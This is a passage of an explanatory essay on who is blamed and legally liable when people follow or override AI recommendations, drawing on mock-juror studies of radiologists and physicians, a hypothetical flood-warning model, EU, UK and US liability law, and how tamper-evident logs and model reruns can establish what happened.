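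The way an AI system is presented may affect how much people blame it. In an experiment in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, participants gave more blame to an AI described as having a mind. The description called it Tony and said it could make intentional decisions and liked playing the guitar. But Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between how much fault jurors assigned to the AI and how human they considered the AI systems they used every day. People's general beliefs about AI may matter less than how the particular system is described. A developer that gives its flood model a name and a personality could therefore lead people to blame the model more, but a court would have to assign that blame to somebody else.

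### Radiologists who contradict the AI

In a malpractice trial, the doctor may be the only defendant, and the AI's output serves as evidence about her. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes an experiment that Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality.

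In the brain bleed case, the radiologist missed the bleed in every version of the story. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

Some participants whose story had the AI missing the bleed also learned its false omission rate, the share of scans cleared by the AI that do contain a bleed. Only a third of them sided with the patient. Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think AI gets everything right until they see its error rate. This makes sense for a radiologist who contradicts the AI, and Bernstein reports that people were more sympathetic to such radiologists too, but it is less clear why seeing the error rate would help a radiologist who agreed with the AI. Perhaps jurors who see the rate realize that some bleeds are missed without anyone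 being careless.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, which the same team published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tests whether it matters when the radiologist sees the AI's result. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, she read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it first without the AI and again with it. When she read the scan once, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when she read it twice.

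The 53% is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, which used the same case. The two experiments had different samples, but the comparison suggests that a second reading removed most of the penalty for contradicting the AI.

The double reading combines an extra look at the scan with an independent opinion, so it is unclear which the participants valued. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the study did not explore the reasons. In one respect the radiologist who read the scan twice did worse, because she missed the bleed both times. Participants may have seen the extra reading as a sign of care. If so, a procedure can make an operator look less at fault without making her more likely to catch an error.

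AJMC (2026) notes that it is also unknown whether a double reading would help when the AI misses the abnormality too. This case is the closest to the flood, where the model was wrong and the officer agreed with it.

Participants in these experiments already knew that the patient had a bleed when they judged the radiologist. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that it is hard to persuade jurors to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has shown it to them. A correct AI flag probably makes this hindsight problem worse, because the AI had pointed out the abnormality to the radiologist at the time.

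### Doctors who accept or reject treatment advice

Legal scholars once expected that doctors who followed unusual advice from an AI would risk liability, since malpractice law favours standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this in March 2020 and analysed answers from 1,356 US adults. In the scenario, an AI recommended either a standard or a much higher dose of a chemotherapy drug for a woman with ovarian cancer. Her physician either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

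*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The study included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The data are from 2023 and 2024.

The table lists the average ratings by the treatment the patient received. A higher number means a more reasonable decision and a lower risk of liability.

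| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard | The other dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | The other dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 sample, following the AI's advice raised the rating by 1.22 points for either dose, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points whatever the AI had advised. A physician who rejects unusual advice gets the smaller increase for standard care but not the larger one for following the AI. One who rejects standard advice gets neither, which explains why that decision was rated worst in every group.

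Tacconelli and colleagues describe their US result as a replication, and the order of the four ratings is the same. But the AI's support made a difference of only 0.42 points in 2023, about a third as much as before, so the legal advantage of following an AI may be smaller than the first experiment suggested. The drop doesn't show that attitudes changed, because the two teams recruited participants through different companies.

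The German physicians were more lenient than the US adults. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, they rated it as highly as the standard one. They worked at four academic hospitals, and the researchers recruited fewer physicians than planned.

The treatment always harmed the patient, so the AI's advice turned out to be bad whenever the physician followed it and good whenever she rejected it. The participants therefore thought better of physicians who followed bad advice than of those who rejected good advice. They never judged a physician who rejected bad advice, because her patient would have had no reason to sue.

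### Why the results seem to conflict

The experiments asked different people about different situations:

| Story | Who judged | Was the AI right? | What the person did | Could participants blame the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone oversight | The operators | Yes, until a crash nobody could prevent | Chose among the actions left by the AI | Yes, on a separate scale |
| Bank loans | People imagining themselves in the team, or observers | Unknown | Shared the work | Yes, by giving the person less |
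| Generative AI lawsuits | Mock jurors | No | Varied | At first, then not |
| Missed brain bleed | Mock jurors | Yes or no, depending on the group | Missed the bleed | No, they judged only the radiologist |
| Cancer treatment | Mock jurors and physicians | Only when the physician rejected its advice | Accepted or rejected the advice | No, they judged only the physician |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in whom participants could blame, shown in the last column. When participants divide responsibility between a person and an AI, they can assign some of it to the AI. When they judge only the person, they use the AI's result to infer what she could have known. If the AI found the bleed she missed, her mistake looks avoidable, but if the AI missed it too, the bleed looks hard to see. This is why AI both raised and lowered blame within a single experiment by Bernstein and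 colleagues.

Blame also depends on who is judging. In the fourth study by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants assigned themselves 8 to 10 points less blame than they assigned another person in the same situation. Professional loyalties may have a similar effect. In surveys summarised in *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, whereas physicians more often blame developers and institutions.

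The duty officer's case is closest to those of the radiologist whose AI also missed the bleed and the physician who followed standard advice. Mock jurors were fairly lenient towards both, which suggests that agreeing with "do not evacuate" would count in her favour. But neither had a contrary report like the fire crew's. An officer who heard about water on the road and followed the AI anyway might look as careless as a radiologist who ignored a correct AI flag, because both would have dismissed a correct warning. None of these experiments tested a case in which the AI was wrong and another person was right.

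### From a story to a trial

Vignettes are much more reliable for showing that a detail affects people's judgments than for predicting a verdict. The 75% who sided with the patient were individuals answering alone after reading a short story. Real jurors hear witnesses, argue with each other and have to live with the result. Tobia and colleagues note that jurors would also hear opposing experts on whether the physician should have followed the AI. In the cancer story, participants were told that the treatment had caused the harm, which lawyers in a real case might dispute.

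Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, so judgements like these may influence settlements more than verdicts. Tacconelli and colleagues say there are not yet enough real negligence cases involving medical AI to study instead. The available stories come mostly from banks and hospitals, and none involves a city that has to decide overnight for thousands of people.

### The incentive to agree

Baird, one of the radiology researchers, describes the incentive in Penn State's account: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A radiologist who follows a false alarm orders another scan, and the patient bears the worry and much of the cost.

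The figures from the brain bleed case give a rough idea of how strong the incentive is. Suppose following the AI harms the patient with probability *q* and overruling it does so with probability *p*. If harm occurs, about 50% of mock jurors side against a radiologist who agreed with the AI and about 75% against one who contradicted it. Her risk of blame is then 0.50 × *q* if she follows the advice and 0.75 × *p* if she overrules it, so following is safer for her whenever *q* is less than 1.5 × *p*. If overruling carries a 2% risk for the patient, following is safer for the radiologist as long as it carries a risk below 3%. These percentages come from one invented case, and a real radiologist would also think about her patient, but they show how fear of blame can favour the more dangerous choice.

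This incentive would be considerably weaker if radiologists first read the scan without the AI. At 53% instead of 75%, following the AI would be safer for the radiologist only up to a risk of about 2.1%. Disclosing error rates could strengthen or weaken the incentive, depending on whether it reduces blame more for radiologists who agree with the AI or for those who contradict it.

The duty officer has a similar reason to agree with whatever the screen shows. Suppose the model recommends an evacuation and she suspects a false alarm. If she agrees, the city pays for the buses, but if she decides that people should stay, she is personally responsible for that decision. An organisation that investigates only accidents adds to the pressure to agree. If she rejects ten recommendations in a year and is right about eight, the two mistakes may each lead to an inquiry. Her managers would see only the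 times she overruled the model and was wrong, unless they also reviewed the rejections that did no harm.

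## Who is legally liable?

The duty officer has good reason to worry about an inquiry, but she is unlikely to pay damages for the flood herself. The injured residents' lawyers will look for a defendant with money or insurance, and for a legal rule that makes that defendant liable. They have four main routes, which are also open to the patient whose brain bleed a radiologist missed after an AI system had found nothing.

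| Route | What the claimant must prove | In the flood | In the missed bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence of the operator | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and resulting harm | The officer ignored the fire crew's report | The radiologist accepted the AI's result without reading the scan properly |
| Negligence of the deploying organisation | The same, for the organisation's own choices | The city never tried the model with a failed gauge | The hospital gave its staff no training in the system |
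| The organisation's liability for its employees | That an employee was negligent in the course of her work | The city pays for the officer's carelessness | The hospital pays for the radiologist's |
| Strict product liability of the developer | A defective product, damage, and a causal link between them | The model had no check for frozen inputs | The system misses bleeds that it should be safe to expect it to find |

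Claimants can also sue the developer in negligence, but they then have to show that its engineers were careless, which is hard to do from outside the company. Strict liability removes that requirement.

### Was the operator careless?

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, issued a non-binding statement in 2026 on how English law applies to harm from AI. The law firm Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies the statement to medicine. The usual test for negligence, named after the *Bolam* case, still applies when a clinician receives an AI recommendation: she is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what she did and that opinion withstands logical analysis. A radiologist who understands an AI system too poorly to oversee it risks liability, and one who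 refuses to use a system that reliably finds tumours might too.

The patient loses if responsible radiologists would have relied on the AI in the same way. Otherwise, she must still prove on the balance of probabilities that proper care would have prevented the harm. Suppose experts agree on the chance that a careful reading would have revealed the bleed in time to prevent her injury. She receives full compensation if that chance was 60% but nothing if it was 40%, even though the radiologist was careless. Clyde & Co expect causation to be difficult to prove where nobody can reproduce what the AI would have generated if the clinician had used it properly.

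The flood claim may fail even if the officer was careless, because the city may not have owed the residents a duty of care. A radiologist owes her patient such a duty, but English law does not generally make public authorities liable for failing to protect people from a danger they did not create. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), police officers put up a warning sign on an icy road after an accident, then removed it and left. A driver died there soon afterwards. The Supreme Court held that the police had owed him no duty, because they had not made the road more dangerous than they found it. The residents would need to show that an exception applies, for example that the city had undertaken to warn them and they had relied on that undertaking.

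### What the employer has to answer for

An employer can be liable for an employee's actions without being at fault itself, but only if the employee was negligent. If nine out of ten duty officers would have accepted the recommendation, the officer probably met the standard of care, and the city would not be liable on this basis.

The residents could then criticise the city's own choices: one officer for the whole city, no test with a failed gauge, and a procedure that required a second opinion only before an evacuation. These are stronger grounds than the officer's four minutes, though it would still be unclear whether the city owed the residents a duty. A British hospital would find it harder than the city to defend itself. Clyde & Co report that an NHS trust has a "non-delegable" duty to its patients, so it is unlikely to escape liability by blaming a defective AI tool. Somebody must usually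 still have been careless, but that person does not have to be an employee.

If a clinician uses an AI reasonably but its output is wrong and the patient is harmed, Clyde & Co expect a claim against the clinician to fail, which leaves the developer or supplier as the target. But the UK's product liability statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, does not fit software well unless the software is part of a physical product. The Act may cover AI inside a scanner but not a chatbot that gives the same wrong answer. A patient harmed because of the chatbot's answer could therefore have no one to sue successfully, which is the legal counterpart of a responsibility gap.

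### Strict liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, narrows this gap by defining software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December, which would have left products launched that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. Models launched on or before 8 December stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers dispute whether that directive covers software.

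Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the rules into national law. If a government is late, residents generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private developer, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it and, if its purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to fulfil that purpose. Both factors count against the flood model. The missing check for frozen inputs is better evidence of a defect than the wrong forecast. The forecast alone doesn't prove a defect, because a flood will follow about one in 17 of even a perfect model's 6% forecasts.

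The developer might reply that it supplied only information. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product under the new rules. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of the old rules in *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021). A newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The residents have a better case than the newspaper reader because the flood model's fault lies in how the software processes river levels. But developers could still argue that the cases are comparable, and courts have yet to decide whether that argument holds for AI recommendations.

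If the residents prove a defect, the officer's agreement doesn't reduce the developer's liability to them, because Article 13 doesn't allow a reduction for a third party's act or omission. Suppose a resident loses €100,000 and a court finds the officer 40% to blame. The developer still owes the resident €100,000 and has to use national law to try to recover part of it from the city. Only the fault of the resident, or of someone she is responsible for, can reduce what she receives, and the developer's contract with the city can't limit it.

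The data supplier may also be liable. A digital service counts as a component if the product needs it to work, and the directive's recitals give the example of live traffic data for a navigation system. If the developer connected the river feed, or agreed to the connection, the developer is liable for the feed's defects, and so is the supplier. The claimant can then recover the full amount from either of them.

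Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. After the flood, a resident can recover for a ruined kitchen, but a baker can't recover for an oven he used only for business, nor can the city recover the cost of its rescue operation. A city that built its own model may not be strictly liable, even though the directive treats anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer. The directive defines "putting into service" as first use in the course of a commercial activity, and running a public emergency service may not be one.

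### Disclosure and presumptions

Residents whose street flooded don't know how the model treated a stuck gauge. Under Article 9 of the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which helps when the evidence is several gigabytes of model output.

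Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but makes it lighter. A court presumes that a product is defective in three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to disclose.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred.
- The damage resulted from an obvious malfunction in ordinary circumstances or foreseeable use.

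The court also presumes that an established defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely.

In the flood case, the residents could present evidence of the flooding, the lack of a warning and the investigators' finding about the gauge, which should make their claim plausible. The developer's design documents would show that there was no check, and if the developer refused to hand them over, the court would presume a defect. Injury to people who stayed at home is a typical result of a flood model wrongly advising against evacuation, so the court would probably presume causation as well.

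The developer can rebut all of these presumptions. Its best evidence would come from rerunning the model with the levels a working gauge would have sent. If the estimate rises from 6% to 55%, the missing check mattered. If it rises only to 9% and the screen still shows "do not evacuate", the residents would have stayed at home anyway, and the developer has a good defence on causation. The directive also allows the developer to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. This argument would have less success, because engineers have long known that sensors freeze.

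Disclosure also has limits that the presumptions don't fix. A defendant has to produce only evidence at its disposal, so the residents can't use Article 9 to obtain a screen that nobody saved. If the city holds the recommendation log and the residents sue only the developer, they have to rely on national procedure, rather than Article 9, to get the log. The presumptions also don't apply to a negligence claim against the city.

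In a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, the European Commission sought to help people bring claims based on fault. The directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. The withdrawal made little difference to the flood victims, because a recital excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person then decided. The reason given was that such harm is no harder to trace to a human act than harm without AI. The experiments on faulty advice cast doubt on that reasoning, since advice can change how the person sees the case.

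### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties that regulators enforce. It does not give victims a right to compensation, though a breach of those duties may help a claimant. The "provider" develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The "deployer" uses the system under its own authority. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires providers to design for effective human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

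These duties are not yet in force. According to the law firm Cooley, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. The National Law Review lists medical devices as an example of such products, so diagnostic AI will mostly have the later date.

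Whether the flood model is high-risk depends on how it is used. Two entries in Annex III, as adopted in 2024, come close to covering it. One covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. River flooding is not on that list, and a model that advises on evacuation doesn't operate a water supply. The other covers systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set priorities for dispatching them. A model that only estimates how likely a district is to flood seems to fall outside this entry too. If the agency used the model's percentages to decide which district gets fire crews and rescue boats first, the entry would probably apply.

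So the oversight duty may not cover the flood model, whose errors can drown people, even though it covers software that ranks job applicants. If the Act doesn't impose safety requirements on the model, the residents seeking compensation also can't use a breach of those requirements to establish a presumption of defect.

### Reform in the United Kingdom

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, provisionally proposes to close the gap for pure software. Its consultation, *Product liability* (Law Commission), runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. The proposals would treat software and AI systems as products whether or not they come on a physical medium. They would also introduce a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. "Exceptional" may be a higher bar than the EU's "excessive", though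 the wording could change.

The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate. Until then, an English claimant who can't prove negligence has a much weaker case against the developer of a stand-alone system than a claimant in the EU. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the taskforce thinks developers are more likely to be liable the more a system can do without human input. On that view, the developer of a system that only recommends is less likely to be liable, so claims are more likely to focus on the operator and her employer.

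### The United States

State courts ask whether a physician showed the care and skill of a reasonably competent colleague in the same field. Experts usually testify about what that standard required, and an AI recommendation is one piece of evidence. Mock jurors have been lenient towards doctors who follow AI advice, but this doesn't change the legal test. Many physicians are not employees of the hospital where they work, so the hospital isn't automatically liable for their negligence. A city may be even harder to sue, because many states give public bodies immunity for discretionary decisions.

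Product liability claims over software have had mixed results. *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) concerned a tool that assessed defendants' risk for New Jersey judges deciding on pretrial release. A mother sued the foundation behind the tool after a man released under this system allegedly killed her son. A federal appeals court held that the tool was not a product under state law, partly because it provided information and recommendations to a decision-maker. The flood model could be described in much the same way. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app proceed insofar as they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it.

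How much each defendant pays depends on the state's rule for dividing liability. Suppose a jury awards a patient $1 million and finds the AI developer 99% at fault and the hospital 1%, and the developer is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole $1 million from the hospital, which is left with a worthless claim for $990,000 against the developer. If each defendant owes only its own share, the hospital pays $10,000 and the patient never receives the other $990,000. Many states compromise, for example by making a defendant liable for the whole sum only if its share of the fault is above a certain percentage.

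A Colorado law on automated decisions, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, divides liability by fault. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* contrasts it with the state's earlier AI law, which the firm associates with joint and several liability. The rule on relative fault applies only to claims of unlawful discrimination, as the law firm Finnegan explains, and the developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended. The domains listed in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* include health care and essential government services, which might cover both the bleed and the flood, but an ordinary missed diagnosis would not fall under the fault rule. A patient whose bleed the AI missed because it worked badly for people of her ethnic group might have a discrimination claim.

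The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, it covers software that makes or facilitates recommendations, which would remove the obstacle in *Rodgers*. A deployer could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was solvent and within the court's jurisdiction, unless the deployer was independently liable. In the flood, the city might remain in the case because it failed to test the model.

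The SAFE AI Act, so far only an outline of a planned bill, is aimed at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) reports that the act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A specialised flood model is not a frontier model, and a recommendation that an officer accepts may not count as the model's own action. The proposal seems better suited to cases such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers.

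### Should developers bear more of the liability?

One argument for moving liability to developers is that they are best placed to prevent foreseeable harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gives this reason for its model state bill, which treats frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The same reasoning applies to the flood. One engineer could have protected every city that used the model by adding a check for frozen gauges, whereas each duty officer would have had to notice the fault on her own, at night, from a screen that didn't show it. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary of the AI LEAD Act makes the economic argument that society pays if companies don't answer for unsafe design.

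A pure negligence rule can also leave an injured patient without compensation if the operator and the hospital were both careful. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, told Congress that existing liability law works well for AI in some respects but may penalise the wrong actors and leave victims uncompensated in others.

Critics think developer liability would slow useful technology. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that Hawley's proposals would set back American AI and the economy. A more specific objection is that developers don't control how customers use their systems. The flood model's developer did not put one officer in charge of a whole city, and if the developer had to pay for every result of that decision, the city would have less reason to hire a second officer. VentureBeat (2025) describes Senator Lummis's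 RISE Act of 2025 as a conditional liability shield for developers who disclose how they train and specify their models. Professionals who use AI for their clients would remain responsible for their own advice. This arrangement assumes that a professional who knows a model's limits can guard against its errors, which is only partly true of the radiologists and nurses in the experiments.

Liability could also lead a developer to recommend evacuation too often. Suppose the correct estimate of flood risk for a district is 6% on each of 100 nights, and each flood that catches people at home exposes the developer to €5 million in claims. About six floods would follow, so advising people to stay every night would expose the developer to about €30 million. Recommending evacuation every night would avoid those claims, but the city would pay for about 94 needless evacuations and couldn't recover the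 cost under the EU directive. After a few of them, residents would stop leaving. A court should not treat a well-calibrated 6% estimate as a defect, but a developer that doubts the court will agree has a reason to set the evacuation threshold too low. The city can limit this by tracking false alarms and refusing to renew the contract.

This objection supports a narrow definition of a defect more than it supports protecting developers. Failing to check for a frozen gauge is a design fault that a developer can fix without making the model more prone to false alarms. Making the developer strictly liable for such faults, and the city liable for poor staffing and testing, would give each a reason to correct what it controls. The officer would rarely pay under either approach because her employer usually does, so in practice the dispute is over how much the city and the developer should each pay.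 The choice of rule matters much more for a self-employed physician who carries her own malpractice insurance.

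## What must be recorded, and how can the record be relied on?

Whichever liability rule applies, a court has to establish what happened between 02:10, when the recommendation appeared, and 02:14, when the officer accepted it. If the city kept a recommendation log, a single entry should contain much of the answer. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on AI logging, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. It is easier to decide what an entry should contain after a failure, because one can work backwards from the questions the investigators had to ask.

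### One entry from the flood

The entry below would contain the answers to most of those questions. It is for a system in which the flood model calculates the risk and a language model follows a written instruction, called a prompt, to turn the result into the words on the screen.

| Field | Entry for the riverside district | Question it answers after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Times | Created 02:10:00, opened 02:12:50, answered 02:14:00 | Which came first, her answer or the fire crew's message? |
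| Versions and settings | Flood model 4.2, language model release, prompt 17, evacuation threshold 20% | Which software produced the advice, and had anyone approved it? |
| Inputs and their age | Upstream gauge 2.31 m, received 02:09, unchanged since 23:40 | Was the model using current data? |
| Output | "Do not evacuate" | What did the system recommend? |
| Stated uncertainty | 6% chance of flooding, no data warning | How much doubt did the system express? |
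| Screen | Image of the page as it appeared | Could she see the figure, the gauge reading and a way to reject? |
| Viewer | Officer 31, nobody else | Who had a chance to object? |
| Response | Accepted | Did she follow, change or reject the recommendation? |
| Time taken | 70 seconds from opening | Did she have time to check? |
| Reason | "No reports to the contrary" | What did she believe she knew? |

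It is easy to record the age of an input incorrectly. The frozen gauge kept transmitting, so each reading arrived with a fresh time and looked a minute old. The time the value last changed is more useful, because it shows that the reading had not changed for 150 minutes. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a European draft on logging, defines an "event" to include an expected change that does not occur. A reading that stays at 2.31 m through hours of heavy rain fits this definition. The ISO/IEC draft lists outlier inputs among the triggers for logging, but that trigger would have missed the fault if 2.31 m is an ordinary level for the river.

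The order of events in the record is reliable only if the systems' clocks agree. The radio system logged the fire crew's call at 02:05. If its clock was ten minutes slow, the crew really called at 02:15, a minute after the officer accepted the recommendation, so their message could not have warned her. The ISO/IEC draft requires the technical documentation to justify the accuracy of timestamps, but the city would also have to compare its clocks with each other.

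The officer answered after four minutes but had the page open for only 70 seconds. The entries for other districts may explain the first 170 seconds. If she was answering three other recommendations, the delay is evidence about staffing rather than her care. Her stated reason suggests she had not taken in the fire crew's message, though she may just have tapped the first item on a menu.

Suppose the city had stored only the time, the model version and the data sources. An engineer could still tell which gauge to examine. But the record would be the same whether the officer accepted the recommendation after phoning a colleague, accepted it without reading it, rejected it and was overruled, or never opened the page. Any account of what she did would depend entirely on people's memories.

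A log can easily have this gap, because software can record its own activity automatically. The safety-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) records the model, its settings, and the time and length of each call, among other things. All of this concerns the software. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends also recording the changes that users make. That would still leave out an officer who accepted a recommendation unchanged, unless the log also recorded acceptances.

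An entry about one night also leaves out decisions people made months earlier. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes storing these decisions, each with a named owner and a reason, in the same record as the technical events. They include approvals, formal statements about matters such as testing, and "risk waivers", which permit someone to depart from a normal safeguard under stated conditions. In the flood, one entry might show who approved model 4.2 and which tests that person had seen. Another might show who agreed to do without a second source of river levels until the next budget. Without such entries, the most detailed evidence would concern the officer, who had the least power over how the system worked, and she could easily become a moral crumple zone.

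### How a chain of codes exposes a change

Somebody at the agency could make the officer look reckless by changing 6% to 60% after the flood. The usual protection is a hash, a short code that a fixed calculation derives from a text. Changing one character of the text changes the code completely. Ojewale and colleagues calculate each entry's hash from its contents and the previous entry's hash, which links the entries in a chain.

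In a toy version, each entry's code comes from adding the flood estimate to the previous code, multiplying by 73 and keeping the last three digits. The first entry has no previous code, so it uses a fixed starting value, here 100.

| Entry | Estimate | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, hill district | 12% | (100 + 12) × 73 = 8,176 | 176 |
| 2, riverside district | 6% | (176 + 6) × 73 = 13,286 | 286 |
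| 3, harbour district | 9% | (286 + 9) × 73 = 21,535 | 535 |

If someone changes the estimate in entry 2 to 60%, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets (176 + 60) × 73 = 17,228. The code should be 228, but the log has 286. If the forger also changes 286 to 228, entry 3 fails the check, because (228 + 9) × 73 = 17,301, which gives 301 instead of the stored 535. To hide one change, the forger has to recalculate the code of every later entry.

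Three-digit codes would be easy to match by trial and error. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard hash function with about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

But a forger with full access to the log can recalculate the whole chain in moments. The codes would then be 176, 228 and 301, and every check would succeed. Cutting off the last entries also leaves a consistent chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that repeating the calculation confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but for a plain chain this is true only if the auditor has a code from somewhere the forger could not reach. Their design allows several ways to provide one.

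The simplest is an independent timestamp. Suppose that at 03:00 the city's system sends the latest code, 535, to an outside service, which returns a signed statement that it received 535 at that time. Anyone who later rewrites entry 2 ends up with the code 301, which doesn't match the signed statement. The streets were flooded by 05:30, so the timestamp would probably predate any motive to cheat. If the city sent its codes only once a day, a forger might have until the evening to rewrite the record.

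A digital signature identifies who wrote an entry. The writer signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. This stops outsiders from forging entries, but an agency that holds all the keys can still rewrite them. The developer's system could sign the recommendation and the officer's login could sign her response, so that neither side can rewrite the other's part on its own.

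Separate custody means someone with no stake in the outcome keeps a copy. The copy also protects against loss, since a chain can show that an entry is missing but cannot restore it. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a ledger run by a neutral party. Companies that refuse to share their raw logs could publish signed references and hashes, so an auditor can confirm how the records connect without reading the confidential parts.

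All of these methods protect a record only once somebody has written it, so they would have preserved the false reading of 2.31 m. They also can't reveal an event that never reached the log, such as the fire crew's message. Ojewale and colleagues accept that a verified log is complete only "relative to the stored log". An auditor can notice a missing entry if another source shows that it should be there. For example, if the developer's server counted 41 recommendations that night and the city's log has 40, one is missing. No such count exists for radio messages that nobody connected to the system.

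### Running the model again

An investigator may also want to feed the stored inputs back into the model. With ordinary forecasting software, the flood model should show 6% again. But the investigator needs the actual readings, because a hash only lets her confirm a text or number she already has. She can't turn it back into the original. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* stores only hashes of its prompts and responses unless the user asks for the full text. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026), a study of a language-model pipeline, also leaves the raw prompts and responses out of its published files, so outsiders can check its calculations but can't replay the exchanges with the model.

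A language model may give a different answer even when the investigator has everything needed to repeat the query. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each candidate token, and most systems then choose among the candidates partly at random. If the operator sets the "temperature" to zero, the system always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

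In practice, running a model again on the same prompt often doesn't reproduce its answer, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which one model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

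The differences begin with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and stores 1,000. When it adds another 4, it stores 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it stores as 1,010.

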